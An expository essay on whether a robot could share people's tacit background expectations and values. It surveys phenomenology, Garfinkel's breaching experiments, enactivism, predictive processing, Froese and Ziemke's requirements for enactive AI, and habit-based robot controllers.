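# Can a robot share people's background expectations and values? Enactivist arguments for and against

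## What a background of expectations is, and what an ensouled robot would be

People understand one another by relying on a background of skills, habits and expectations that they almost never state. This background covers how bodies behave, what objects are for, what counts as good manners and which things matter more than others. Twentieth-century philosophers and sociologists described it to explain how human speech and action make sense at all. Their descriptions have since become part of a dispute over whether a robot could have such a background and share it with the people around it.

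Suppose an elderly visitor sits down in somebody's living room and says to the home robot, "It's cold in here." Literally, she is describing the air, but nearly everyone would hear more in the remark. A person who got up to shut the window would be assuming that the visitor has a body that feels cold, perhaps sooner than a younger person's would, and that she is making a request but phrasing it as an observation because guests don't give orders. The person would also be assuming that "in here" means the room, that the house belongs to someone else who may have views about the thermostat, that the visitor's comfort matters more this evening than saving heat, and that setting fire to the curtains is not an acceptable way to warm her. The list has no obvious end, and nobody goes through it before getting up.

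A robot could pass this test with a single rule that raises the heating by two degrees when somebody says "cold", so one right response shows very little. The rule fails if the visitor says the same words approvingly into an open fridge, or mutters them after a family quarrel. A person would handle both cases without new instructions, and the dispute is about this ability.

### The background in philosophy and sociology

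Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it), spoke of the horizon of an experience. Someone looking at the front of a house sees it as having a back, and rooms, and a street beyond, though none of that is in view. She expects the back of the house without inferring it, and would be surprised to walk round and find the plywood props of a film set. Husserl tied these expectations to the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, quoting the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, explains Husserl's "I can" as the idea that people perceive things in terms of what they can do with them. To someone with arms, the window in the cold room looks like something she can shut.

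Martin Heidegger, for a time Husserl's assistant, moved the discussion in *Being and Time* (1927) from things people look at to things people use, which he called equipment. He argued that a piece of equipment is what it is only in relation to other things and people's purposes. A hammer is a hammer because there are nails, boards, a leaking roof and people who want to keep dry. While the work goes smoothly, the carpenter hardly notices the hammer. When it breaks, he notices both the hammer and everything he needed it for. A radiator is similarly connected to pipes, a boiler, a heating bill and eventually a guest who ought to be comfortable. These connections end in something that somebody cares about. Hubert Dreyfus later based a critique of AI on Heidegger's account.

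Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared ways of living and reacting in which language has its meaning. It appears only a handful of times in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and he never defined it, so commentators have long debated what he meant. The idea is that people can explain one word by another only up to a point, after which understanding depends on agreement in what they do. "Cold", said of weather or of a welcome, has its use among creatures who shiver, fetch blankets and make a fuss of their guests.

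John Searle made "the Background" a technical term. In *Intentionality* (1983), he described it as a set of capacities that are not themselves representations, but without which no belief, wish or sentence could represent anything. His best-known illustration is the verb "cut". People cut grass and cakes in the same literal sense of the word, but someone who was asked to cut a cake and ran a lawnmower over it would have misunderstood the request, and a dictionary definition of "cut" would not have prevented the mistake. Searle separated a deep Background, which all humans share through their biology, from a local one that varies with culture. Understanding the cold room example requires both, since shivering is deep and the indirectness of guests is local.

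He also held that the whole Background is in the head, so a brain kept alive in a vat with exactly his thoughts would have exactly his Background. Heidegger and Wittgenstein could hardly have accepted this, and the difference matters for robots. If the background is a set of capacities inside one agent, an engineer can ask whether a machine has the right internal structure, but inspecting the machine won't settle the matter if the background lies in practices that people carry on together.

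While the philosophers argued mostly from invented cases, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel collected real ones. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking students to write down an ordinary conversation on the left of a sheet and what the speakers understood they were talking about on the right. One student reported telling his wife that their four-year-old, Dana, had put a penny in a parking meter that day without being lifted up. She replied, "Did you take him to the record store?" A stranger wouldn't see how her question follows, but the right-hand column explains it. She inferred from the meter that they had stopped somewhere. She knew her husband had been to the record store, and wanted to know whether he went before or after collecting the boy from nursery school. He had in fact taken Dana to the shoe repair shop to buy laces, because one had broken a few days earlier,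 which he expected her to remember.

Garfinkel argued that the couple worked out what they meant as they talked. Each remark took its sense from what came before and after it, and each speaker was willing to wait for later remarks to clarify earlier ones. They left their references vague on purpose, or at least with each other's consent. He rejected the explanation that they shared a large stock of facts, and said they were not consulting "precoded entries on a memory drum".

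To show how much people depend on this, Garfinkel told students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend and then insist that the friend clarify commonplace remarks. Later writers call such exercises breaching experiments. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five encounters. When one woman mentioned a flat tyre, the student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tire?" She seemed stunned for a moment, then answered with open hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. When a husband said he was tired, his wife asked whether his muscles ached or his bones, and a few questions later he told her to drop dead. One student's fiancée treated the questions as legitimate for about a minute and a half, then grew jittery, demanded that he stop and hid her face behind a magazine. Several people asked whether the questioner was ill.

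Garfinkel also sent students home to behave as lodgers. Harvey (2012) summarises the exercise in *Researching the Real World*. For 15 to 60 minutes, the students were to be polite and formal, avoid anything personal and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the forty-nine could not go through with it. Some families responded with bewilderment, embarrassment or anger, and most were still unamused after the students explained themselves. The students had broken no rule of courtesy, but their families expected them to behave differently at home.

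This evidence has limits. The students knew what they were supposed to find, chose their own targets and wrote up the results themselves, and Garfinkel printed the excerpts he thought typical. Nobody counted the friends who weren't bothered. Harvey points out that the exercises are not experiments in the classic sense, with controls and a causal hypothesis. They do establish that people have such expectations and think others are obliged to meet them, since the friends took offence at the questions as well as failing to understand them.

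A robot that answered the visitor with "Do you mean the air, or your hands?" would be doing to her roughly what Garfinkel's students did to their friends, though she might forgive a machine for what she would resent in a person. The 1967 reports don't settle this. In *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, Rawls explains that, in Garfinkel's theory, mutual understanding requires constant mutual orientation to expectancies that both sides take for granted. On that account, the robot would have to hold the right expectations about the visitor, and she would have to be able to rely on its holding them.

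### Enactivism and its varieties

Garfinkel described what people expect of one another but did not ask why anything should matter to a creature at all. Enactivists start with that question. Enactivism is a family of views that treat cognition as a living or acting body's engagement with its surroundings rather than the processing of inner representations. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). It owes much to the older philosophers. Hutto, in *Enactivism, From A Wittgensteinian Point of View*, even claims that today's enactivists fully agree with many of the later Wittgenstein's remarks about minds and how they relate to the world.

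The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the central idea with sugar. Sucrose has its chemical properties whether or not anything lives nearby, but it is food only because bacteria can metabolize it. The bacterium's world contains food, though a purely physical and chemical description would not identify sucrose as food. Enactivists say that an organism "brings forth" its world in this sense, without creating the sugar itself.

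The theory rests on three concepts: autonomy, precariousness and sense-making. A system is autonomous if its processes produce and sustain one another and so mark it off from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it runs without a human operator, which is a much weaker requirement. An autonomous system's boundary can shift. Some spiders breathe under water through an air bubble trapped in their abdominal hairs, and enactivists count the bubble as part of the self-sustaining system while it lasts. A system is precarious if its processes would run down if they did not keep sustaining one another. An agent engages in sense-making when it treats its surroundings as good, bad or indifferent for its own continuation.

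A thermostat switches at seventeen degrees because a householder chose that number, and it will last just as long in a cold house. But seventeen degrees can be bad for a visitor, whose body has to work to stay warm. Enactivists argue that her standards of good and bad come from the activity of staying alive, while an ordinary machine gets its standards from outside.

How much follows from this depends on what "sense-making" means. Some enactivists use the word only for the self-regulation of living things. Others say that such self-regulation brings with it a perspective, concern, feeling and meaning. The first usage is hard to dispute, but it would exclude robots from little except biology. The second would exclude a non-living robot from meaning altogether, but its defenders need an argument that if a system regulates itself so as to persist, things matter to it. Much of the dispute about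 robots is over whether that inference holds.

Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) distinguish four versions of enactivism in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, and each requires something different of the robot in the cold room.

Life-based enactivists ground cognition in the self-production of living things. They are usually called "autopoietic", from the Greek for self-making, though some of them object to the label. On their view, the robot would need something of its own to lose. Ezequiel Di Paolo and his co-authors find cycles of self-regulation beyond metabolism, in bodily habits and social life, which raises a question about systems that might have one kind of cycle without the others.

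Sensorimotor enactivists treat action as essential to perception. They hold that perceiving a draught is partly knowing how the feeling will change as one leans towards the window or away from it. This does not obviously require a metabolism. A robot with a mobile body and skin-like sensors might learn such patterns, and engineers find this version of enactivism the easiest to work with.

Participatory enactivists look at what happens between agents. In participatory sense-making, agents make meaning through an interaction whose own dynamics affect what each of them does. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, and their attempts to stop keep it going even though neither wants it to continue. In the living room, the host glances at the thermostat, the visitor says "Oh, don't trouble yourself", and he gets up anyway. She may not have decided whether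 she wanted the heating on until he moved. If meaning arises like that, the robot has to take part in the exchange, and reading her face well from across the room is not enough. Miłkowski and colleagues describe the participants as autonomous agents, so the life-based demand may apply here too.

Radical enactivists such as Hutto deny that mental representations explain cognition, at least in its basic forms. If they are right, an engineer could not give a robot a background of expectations by loading it with descriptions of the world. Rodney Brooks built robots that performed simple tasks without detailed internal knowledge of their environments, because features of the surroundings were enough to trigger the right behaviour. Those robots avoided representation but had no stake in anything, so a robot can meet the radical demand without meeting the life-based one.

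Miłkowski and colleagues prefer to treat such positions as heuristics rather than rivals. They think the positions are useful for finding the mechanisms behind a given piece of behaviour but too abstract to predict much alone. This is sensible advice for a psychologist, but it is less helpful for judging a robot, because the life-based view sets a condition that a machine either meets or doesn't.

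Not every theorist who stresses the body is an enactivist. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, describes a weak form of embodiment, developed by Alvin Goldman, in which brain representations with a bodily format matter most and the actual limbs play a marginal part. By that standard, a robot with a sufficiently good internal model of its own body would meet the bodily requirement. Most enactivists would reply that this standard misses the point.

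### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their input and using the error to correct their predictions. An agent's generative model is the system of expectations it uses to predict its sensory input. In these terms, the background is the part of the model that predicts so well that nobody notices it. When a friend asks what one means by "flat tire", the prediction error is very large.

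An agent cannot correct its model completely at every surprise, because signals are noisy. It has to weigh them. The weight is called precision, and it equals the inverse of the variance, so a precise expectation or signal is one with little spread. When both the expectation (the prior) and the signal follow bell-shaped distributions and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate (the posterior) as a weighted average:

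posterior = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

Suppose the robot's model predicts 22 °C, because the householder set the heating to 22 on Monday, and gives this prediction a precision of 4. A sensor near the visitor's chair reads 17 °C, with a precision of 1. The posterior is (4 × 22 + 1 × 17) / 5 = 21 °C. If the two precisions were swapped, the posterior would be (1 × 22 + 4 × 17) / 5 = 18 °C.

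The same sum can be written as a correction to the estimate. The error is 17 − 22 = −5 degrees, and the estimate moves by a fraction of that error equal to the signal's share of the total precision. The fraction is one fifth in the first calculation, which gives 21 °C, and four fifths in the second, which gives 18 °C. The room and the sensor are the same in both, but a robot that estimates 21 °C has some reason to treat the visitor's complaint as a mistake, while one that estimates 18 °C has good reason to act on it. On this theory, much of what people call judgement would consist in having learned the right precisions, such as how far to trust a sensor by a draughty window or a guest who rarely complains.

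Instead of changing its estimate, the robot could remove the error by keeping its expectation of 22 °C and turning up the heating until the sensor reads 22 °C. Active inference is the reduction of prediction error by acting on the world as well as by changing expectations. Theorists who use it often write an agent's goals into the model as expectations, so the agent both predicts 22 °C and works to bring it about. The expectation has to come from somewhere, and in the living room the householder chose it.

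The arithmetic also helps the robot revise a temperature only after somebody has decided that temperature is the quantity at issue. The visitor may have meant the draught on her ankles, or that nobody has talked to her since lunch. A bigger model could include these as variables, and defenders of predictive processing expect learning to supply them. The formula is much more certain than the claim that learning could supply everything a person would bring to the remark.

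Predictive processing and enactivism are in tension. The original enactivists deny that minds compute over representations of a ready-made world, and a generative model looks very much like such a representation. But predictive processing also describes an agent that acts to keep its sensory states within liveable bounds, which is close to sense-making, and some philosophers want to combine the two theories. Gallagher uses the free-energy principle, a mathematical generalisation of predictive processing that its proponents apply to living systems in general, to examine whether they can be combined.

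### What "ensouled" means

So far, the visitor's comfort has been one more thing that a robot might predict or fail to predict. Jeffrey White proposes ensouled robots, which would also have a purpose of their own that makes her comfort matter to them. In *Variable Value Alignment by Design; averting risks with robot religion*, White (2024) takes the word "soul" from Augustine and uses it to mean a purpose in life, a personal source of meaning and an overarching orientation towards certain values. A robot would not need anything immaterial to have a soul in this sense. White looks for the physical basis of such an orientation in how brains develop, and hopes to reproduce it in robots.

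White's proposal also includes value orientations and project ideals. A value orientation is a lasting disposition to find some things worth pursuing, which guides how a person judges particular situations. A project ideal is the distant condition a person works towards through life and uses to judge present situations. White connects both to everyday action through the layered picture of the mind common among predictive-processing theorists. Lower layers deal with immediate surroundings over short stretches of time. Higher layers, where the project ideal belongs, hold expectations that change slowly and give direction to long series of actions.

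In the cold room, an ordinary controller compares 17 °C with 22 °C and detects a five-degree shortfall. An ensouled robot would also judge the evening against a lasting purpose, such as keeping everyone in the household cared for, and the shortfall would matter because of that purpose. If the owner had locked the thermostat, the same purpose would give the robot a reason to bring a blanket or talk to the owner. On a single evening, one probably could not tell such a robot from a well-programmed one that had no lasting purpose. The difference should show over months, in conflicts for which nobody had left instructions.

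Being ensouled in this sense is different from being conscious. A conscious robot would feel something when it registered the cold. A lasting purpose could seemingly organise a machine's conduct without any feeling, and a newborn baby feels the cold without having a project ideal. Enactivists may object that purpose and feeling are hard to separate in practice, since they think felt experience arises from the same bodily activity that makes things significant. That would be a claim about how purposes arise, which the definition of "ensouled" does not include.

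Being ensouled also differs from being alive. A bacterium is autonomous and precarious, and by enactive standards it makes sense of its world, but it has no conception of a distant goal to work towards. An ensouled robot would have a long-term purpose but no metabolism. White counts it as an advantage of the idea that robots may outlast individual people and so carry long-term intentions further than any person could. A life-based enactivist is more likely to see that durability as the problem, since on that view things matter to living creatures precisely because they can die.

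How people treat a robot also doesn't show whether it is ensouled. The visitor may thank the robot, name it and feel a pang when somebody switches it off, but children do the same with a stuffed rabbit. Her behaviour reflects something about her, and possibly about the robot's face. A plain metal box that nobody treats kindly might in principle have a lasting purpose.

### Where the views part

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about the robot, and they do so over three questions.

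Can a formal model capture the background, whether through written rules, the weights of a trained network, or the variables of a generative model? Garfinkel's couple were working out what they meant as they spoke. If understanding always works that way, a model fixed in advance will fall short at some point. This objection is much weaker if a learning system can work out meaning in a similar way.

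Does sharing the background require a common form of life? The robot might correctly predict that a chilly guest wants the window shut, without ever having been cold, old or a guest. Some will say that it then shares the guest's expectations in every way that matters. Others will say that it only knows about her expectations, as a good anthropologist can know about a village without sharing its way of life.

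The remaining question is what would count as sharing values. A robot may shut the window because it is following a rule, because it has learned that people approve, or because it has a lasting purpose that makes the visitor's comfort worth pursuing even when the owner would rather save heat. The visitor's hands get warm in all three cases, so the outcome alone doesn't settle the question. People also disagree about whether a guest's comfort matters more than the heating bill, so someone has to specify whose values the robot is supposed to share.

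## The case that only a living body can have a background

Those three questions assume that a robot could have a background of its own, which some enactivists deny. They hold that nothing matters to the robot in the cold room, and that nothing will as long as engineers build robots in anything like the present way. Heidegger traced the radiator, the boiler and the heating bill back to something that somebody cares about. These enactivists say that having a living body is what makes something a somebody who can care.

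Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Things matter only to a system that can cease to exist.
2. A system can cease to exist, in the relevant sense, only if it has to keep producing itself.
3. Present robots do not produce themselves.
4. So nothing matters to present robots, and their "expectations" have meaning only for the people who design and use them.

Froese defends the first premise in *Life is precious because it is precarious*. He holds that life matters to an individual because the individual can die and must constantly create the conditions of its own existence.

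Defenders of the second premise use "cease to exist" in a narrower sense than the one that applies to a robot crushed in a scrapyard. They take this sense from Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's who wrote on the philosophy of biology. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target by feedback, and thought it contained nothing that the goal could belong to. A feedback mechanism may run or stand idle, and "in either state the machine exists", whereas an organism exists only by keeping going. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

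The second half of the conclusion also assumes that an expectation can mean something to a system only if something matters to that system. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers instead ground meaning in a history of selection. On their view, an inner state gets its meaning from what earlier states of its kind were useful for. A trained network arguably has such a history. But the background includes a sense that some things matter more than others, and a robot to which nothing mattered would lack that sense, whatever its inner states represented.

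### A robot with a thirst input

The frame problem is the problem of how an agent picks out what is relevant from a practically endless context. Froese and Ziemke credit robots like Brooks's, which rely on continuous loops between sensors and motors, with real progress on it. Such a robot keeps checking the room, so it has no stored map that could go out of date. But Froese and Ziemke deny that this loop makes anything relevant from the robot's own point of view.

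Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, that has two extra inputs standing for hunger and thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but in Froese and Ziemke's view, saying that it wants a drink is at best a metaphor, because only an observer connects one of those inputs with thirst. They think adding a "value system" just makes the function from sensors to motors more complicated. The home robot might likewise have a variable called "guest comfort", which an engineer could rename "x17" without changing what the robot does.

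The renaming proves less than it seems to, because a person would be just as thirsty if a neuroscientist relabeled the brain cells that respond to dehydration. If her thirst is really her own and the robot's is not, the difference must lie in what the signal is connected to. Enactivists agree, and they think the person's signal is connected to her body's work of keeping itself alive.

Hubert Dreyfus had similar worries but was more pessimistic. He thought that a machine would need a detailed model of a body and motivations very like ours before things could be significant for it as they are for us, and that nobody had a chance of building such a model. Froese and Ziemke considered this too demanding, since simple organisms have a perspective on the world without anything like a human body. They looked instead for the least that a body must do to have such a perspective.

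### Autopoiesis, and value from it

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis in the 1970s as the minimal organisation of a living thing. It is a form of autonomy in which the processes produce physical components. In Varela's later definition, these components continuously regenerate the network that produced them and make the system a distinct unit in the space it exists in. A cell meets this definition, but a car factory doesn't, because the cars it makes are shipped elsewhere and the factory has to be repaired from outside.

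Andreas Weber and Varela derived value from this organisation in *Life after Kant* (2002). Kant had called an organism a natural purpose, meaning that its parts exist for the sake of one another and also produce one another. The parts of a watch serve one another but do not produce one another. Weber and Varela combined Kant's idea with Jonas's to argue that an organism, by producing itself, sets up a self that is distinct from its surroundings. That self is precarious because it needs a constant supply of matter and energy. Events can therefore be good or bad for its continued existence, and no outside observer has to supply the standard.

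Autopoiesis gives only a very crude standard of what is good or bad for an organism. A system is either autopoietic or it isn't, so any event that leaves it alive is as good as any other. A fatal event can't be bad from the organism's perspective, since afterwards the organism no longer exists to have a perspective. Yet living creatures seem to make finer distinctions. For example, someone who is chilly wants the window shut long before hypothermia is a risk.

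Ezequiel Di Paolo filled this gap in 2005 with the concept of adaptivity. He called the range of conditions that a living system can survive its viability set. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, tell whether it is heading towards the edge of that range or away from it. When it gets close enough to the edge, it acts to slow or reverse its course before reaching it.

Suppose that a cell dies when its energy reserve reaches zero, and that two cells have 40 units each. One is gaining a unit a minute and the other is losing two. By the standard of autopoiesis, they are equally well off, because both are alive. At its current rate of loss, the second cell will die in 20 minutes if it is merely robust, whereas an adaptive cell would register the decline and respond, perhaps by moving or by shutting down whatever it could do without. Froese and Ziemke add that the cell can do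 this without an independent view of its environment, by monitoring how much effort it spends on keeping itself going.

On this account, sense-making needs both self-production, which gives the system a stake, and adaptivity, which lets it respond to doing better or worse before it breaks down.

### The bacterium and the charger

The usual illustration is a bacterium in a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. Its receptors in effect compare the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If it is rising, the cell delays its next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts towards the sugar without working out where it is.

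A home robot that returns to its charger when its battery falls to 20 per cent monitors an internal quantity, detects a dangerous trend and acts in time. It may well find its charger more reliably than the bacterium finds sugar. Behaviour alone would give no reason to say that the bacterium has needs and the robot does not.

Froese and Ziemke distinguish robots from organisms by what happens when each runs out of energy. A robot with a flat battery stops working until somebody recharges it, but it remains the same robot throughout. A starved bacterium falls apart because the reactions that sugar fed also maintained the cell, so it needs sugar to exist, not just to function.

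Froese and Ziemke also consider a harder case, EcoBot-II, which Chris Melhuish and colleagues built. Living microbes in its on-board fuel cells powered it by breaking down unrefined biomass. A robot like this could keep itself running if it foraged well enough. Froese and Ziemke still say the engineers imposed the need for biomass, since the robot doesn't make its own wheels or circuits, and they agree with its builders that it is a partnership between a robot and microbes. But they notice that the foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power the foraging. These processes would at least partly sustain one another, which makes the line between the two kinds of system look less sharp than the contrast with an ordinary charger suggests.

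### Two requirements for an enactive AI

From all this, Froese and Ziemke drew two requirements for sense-making. First, a system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. They call this constitutive autonomy, and it is what enactivists mean by autonomy. Second, the system must be able to actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability, which Di Paolo calls adaptivity. They claimed only that both requirements are necessary, and they expected later work to add more.

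Froese and Ziemke thought that no embodied robot of the time met their first requirement, that an agent must put itself together. Engineers arrange a robot's parts, and that arrangement determines what the robot is. Artificial evolution, in which a program breeds and selects robot controllers over many generations, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because somebody has to specify the individuals before the program can select among them. An engineer would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the hard problem of enactive AI.

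Froese and Ziemke judged robots less harshly on adaptivity. They granted that some simulated robots, including ones with self-regulating networks, met a weak version of the requirement because they adjusted how they sensed and moved when something went wrong. These robots did not meet the full version because their designers had chosen the limits they were adjusting to. Froese and Ziemke illustrated the problem with an imaginary robot, borrowed from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving about a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must also stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but it would matter only to the experimenter.

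A robot that learns is no exception on this view. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) argue in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* that a system whose designer has fully specified its identity can only follow the laws in its design, however flexible its behaviour. It may change with experience, but at some level it will reach a functional limit that its designer set. Progress in robotics therefore barely affects the third premise. A robot that can fold laundry and chat about the weather plays no larger part in making its own body than earlier robots did.

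Organisms don't choose their limits either. A bacterium inherits its genes, and its activity can't turn it into a different kind of organism. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that autonomy is always constrained, and require only that a system's limits result partly from its own dynamics. But this condition can be met to different degrees, so a robot that reshapes its own controller through what it does might meet it to a small extent.

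### Whether meaning does anything

Ten years later, Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, judged that neither deep neural networks nor cognitive robotics had fundamentally addressed the problem. They still agreed that things are meaningful for living beings because of their precarious existence, but they also raised an objection to enactivism, their own position. Enactivists usually identify life and mind with physical processes, and if those processes are deterministic, physics already determines everything the organism will do. The fact that sugar is good for a bacterium then seems to make no difference to what the bacterium does.

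Froese and Taguchi proposed revising the concept of nature so that living things involve a real physical indeterminacy, even at the scale of whole bodies. This is a major revision, and it may not do much to explain meaning. In the published reviews of their paper, *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, one reviewer could imagine an artificial agent that made its decisions with quantum models, and so with indeterminacy, yet didn't grasp what its actions meant. The reviewer could also imagine a person who was unable to act otherwise but knew why she acted. Froese and Taguchi concede in their replies that they have not explained how an intention affects movement in practice, and claim only that their proposal allows for this in principle.

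Many philosophers would reject the dilemma. They would say that the sugar is food because of how the whole cell is organised, and that this fact explains the cell's behaviour even if every molecule in it obeys deterministic laws. On this view, the physics and the meaning are compatible descriptions of one process. That seems the better answer, but someone who thinks that a robot's organisation gives meaning to its states can give the same answer. If Froese and Taguchi are right instead, enactivists can't yet say what difference meaning makes to a bacterium, so they can't point to anything that a robot fails to do because its states lack meaning.

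### Does the argument assume a subject?

Riccardo Manzotti and Antonio Chella, who write on machine consciousness, accuse enactivists of assuming the subject they ought to explain. Their objection applies to the first premise and to Weber and Varela's derivation, and it depends on the word "for".

Rust is bad for a car because it shortens the car's life, but nobody thinks this matters to the car. If a lack of sugar is bad for a bacterium only in this sense, that does not make it matter to the bacterium. Enactivists could say that the lack is bad from the bacterium's point of view, but this already assumes that the bacterium has one. The two uses of "sense-making" differ in the same way. A bacterium does differ from a car in that it produces itself, so its own activity helps determine what will prolong its existence. But it is hard to see how that difference alone gives the bacterium a point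 of view.

Froese and Ziemke come close to admitting this. In a footnote, they say that a meaningful perspective does not follow with logical necessity from precarious metabolism, and they ask readers to judge the step by the coherence of the theory it supports. Their use of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every animal lives in its own world of significance (its *Umwelt*), also fits the charge. As they reconstruct it, his reasoning assumes a subject from the start, because it begins with our own experience of acting in a meaningful world. It then moves to our experience of other animals as agents, and only after that infers that an animal's behaviour makes up a world for it.

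This needn't be a vicious circle. Any theory of minds has to start from cases that people already accept, and it is reasonable to notice that the undisputed ones are all alive. But the argument supports the claim that living things have concerns much better than the claim that only living things do. The undisputed cases are also all made of carbon compounds and descended from other organisms, so the enactivist needs a reason to pick out self-production over these other shared features.

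### Whether metabolism is special

Jonas's reason is that an organism has to stay active in order to exist. Taken literally, this is false of some organisms. Microbiologists store *E. coli* in glycerol at −80 °C for years, with its metabolism almost stopped, and then thaw it and grow it. While frozen, the bacterium is about as inactive as a robot in storage. An enactivist can reply that the frozen cell consists of parts that living cells made, and that it will start making them again once it is warm. This reply is fair, but it relies on how the parts were made and no longer on the permanent threat of extinction, which gave Jonas's contrast much of its force.

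Self-maintenance alone isn't enough for things to matter to a system. A candle flame sustains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but no one thinks a draught matters to the flame. Enactivists can exclude the flame because it doesn't regulate itself when it starts to fail, or because it doesn't produce a network of components that produce one another, but neither condition requires a particular chemistry.

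Enactivists have mostly stopped insisting on metabolism. In the late 1970s, Varela extended autonomy beyond self-producing cells to the immune and nervous systems. Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one physical case of autonomy and leave open whether any other would do. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) discuss self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving as a possible basis for norms in artificial agents. These enactivists have therefore not shown that only a *living* body can have a background. They argue that only a self-producing system can have one, and they have not settled whether an engineer could build such a system without building something alive.

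### Whether graded value comes from self-production

Di Paolo's addition creates a further difficulty, because adaptivity supplies the grades of better and worse, and robots can at least imitate adaptivity. The charging robot distinguishes a 60 per cent charge from a 21 per cent charge, and a filling battery from a draining one. Autopoiesis, or self-production, supplies only the claim that the scale belongs to the system. If neither property alone gives a system its own scale of better and worse, the argument depends on the two being connected in the right way.

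A bacterium's behaviour is less closely tied to its metabolism than the standard enactivist example suggests. Julius Adler showed in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely metabolise, and ignores some that it metabolises readily. Its receptors respond to the chemical itself, whether or not it benefits the cell. An enactivist may call such cases mistakes, but then has to explain what makes them mistakes. If they are mistakes because the behaviour doesn't help this cell stay alive, the standard comes from self-production, as the theory requires, but the cell isn't using that standard to steer. If they are mistakes because evolution selected the receptors for finding food, the standard comes from the cell's ancestry, and a robot's training might supply something comparable.

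A creature could also meet both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements without sharing people's background expectations. A bacterium meets both, but it could not understand what Garfinkel's couple said about the shoelaces. Suppose an engineer made the home robot continually rebuild itself from raw materials. It would then have a reason to guard those materials, but no more reason than before to shut the window for a visitor, whose comfort contributes nothing to its survival. People care about many things that do not help them stay alive, and some go on hunger strike for them. Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that enactive theory's account of higher cognition, including complex dealings with other people, remains underdeveloped, and they look to social interaction and play to supply what is missing. Thomas Fuchs looks to conviviality, the living together of embodied creatures.

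### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He challenges the assumption that the right computation would be enough for it. Seth argues that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of, as a program can be from the computer that runs it. He also thinks that the brain makes predictions mainly to regulate the body, including its heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that feelings are rooted in this regulation, which extends down to how cells maintain themselves. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

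"Steam-engine naturalism" is a reply that criticizes Seth's view. The standard objection to views like his comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of material. Seth's defenders can point out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated sum is still a sum, and that nobody has shown consciousness to be more like rain than like arithmetic. Evidence that human feelings involve regulating a living body doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether something else could play the same role.

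Even if Seth is right, things might still have meaning for a robot. Enactivists attribute sense-making to bacteria, and one can accept that without supposing that bacteria feel anything. If this kind of meaning doesn't require feeling, an unfeeling robot might have it too. Seth's view counts against the robot only if we also assume that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing.

The consequences would be more direct if his critics were right. If a computer that did not produce itself could be in pain, the pain would presumably matter to it, and the claim that things matter only to self-producing systems would be false.

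## The case that a robot could have habits and needs of its own

Nobody knows how to build a robot that produces its own body, so some enactivists ask whether a factory-made robot could get norms of its own by sustaining something other than its body. One proposal is that it could form habits that die out unless it keeps acting on them. Another, largely from neuroscientists, is to give the robot a body that can be damaged and leave it to look after that body.

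### Habits that have to be repeated

Ezequiel Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that roboticists give machines "a way of life", meaning mechanisms for acquiring habits. Kiverstein and colleagues call the resulting property sensorimotor autonomy. An agent has it if its patterns of sensing and moving sustain one another, roughly as the reactions in a cell do. A habit depends on neural, muscular and environmental processes that stay organised only because the agent keeps carrying out the habit. The habit is precarious because it will fade if the agent stops.

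Their examples are smoking and drinking coffee on waking. Smoking is the stronger example because it harms the smoker's chances of staying alive, yet she notices lighters, ashtrays and doors to the courtyard that her non-smoking colleagues overlook. Habit seems to give her a standard of relevance that doesn't come from metabolism, and an engineer who can't build a metabolism would like a robot to have such a standard too. Kiverstein and colleagues expect a robot with habits like these to judge situations by whether they help the habits continue. It would then not have to search everything it knows for the few facts that matter.

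### Egbert and Barandiaran's robot

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) presents a controller for simulated robots that forms habits of this kind. The paper compares the controller to a field that people cross on foot. Walkers wear a path into the grass, the path attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back where nobody walks.

In the controller, the field is a sensorimotor space, which contains every possible combination of sensor readings and motor settings. The space has one dimension for each sensor and motor, so a robot with two sensors and two wheels has a four-dimensional space. Each point represents what the robot is sensing and doing at one moment, and its behaviour over time traces a path through the space. Egbert and Barandiaran call the controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. It is a medium because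 it specifies, for each point, what the motors will do next. It is deformable because use changes these instructions, and iterant because repeating a path strengthens it.

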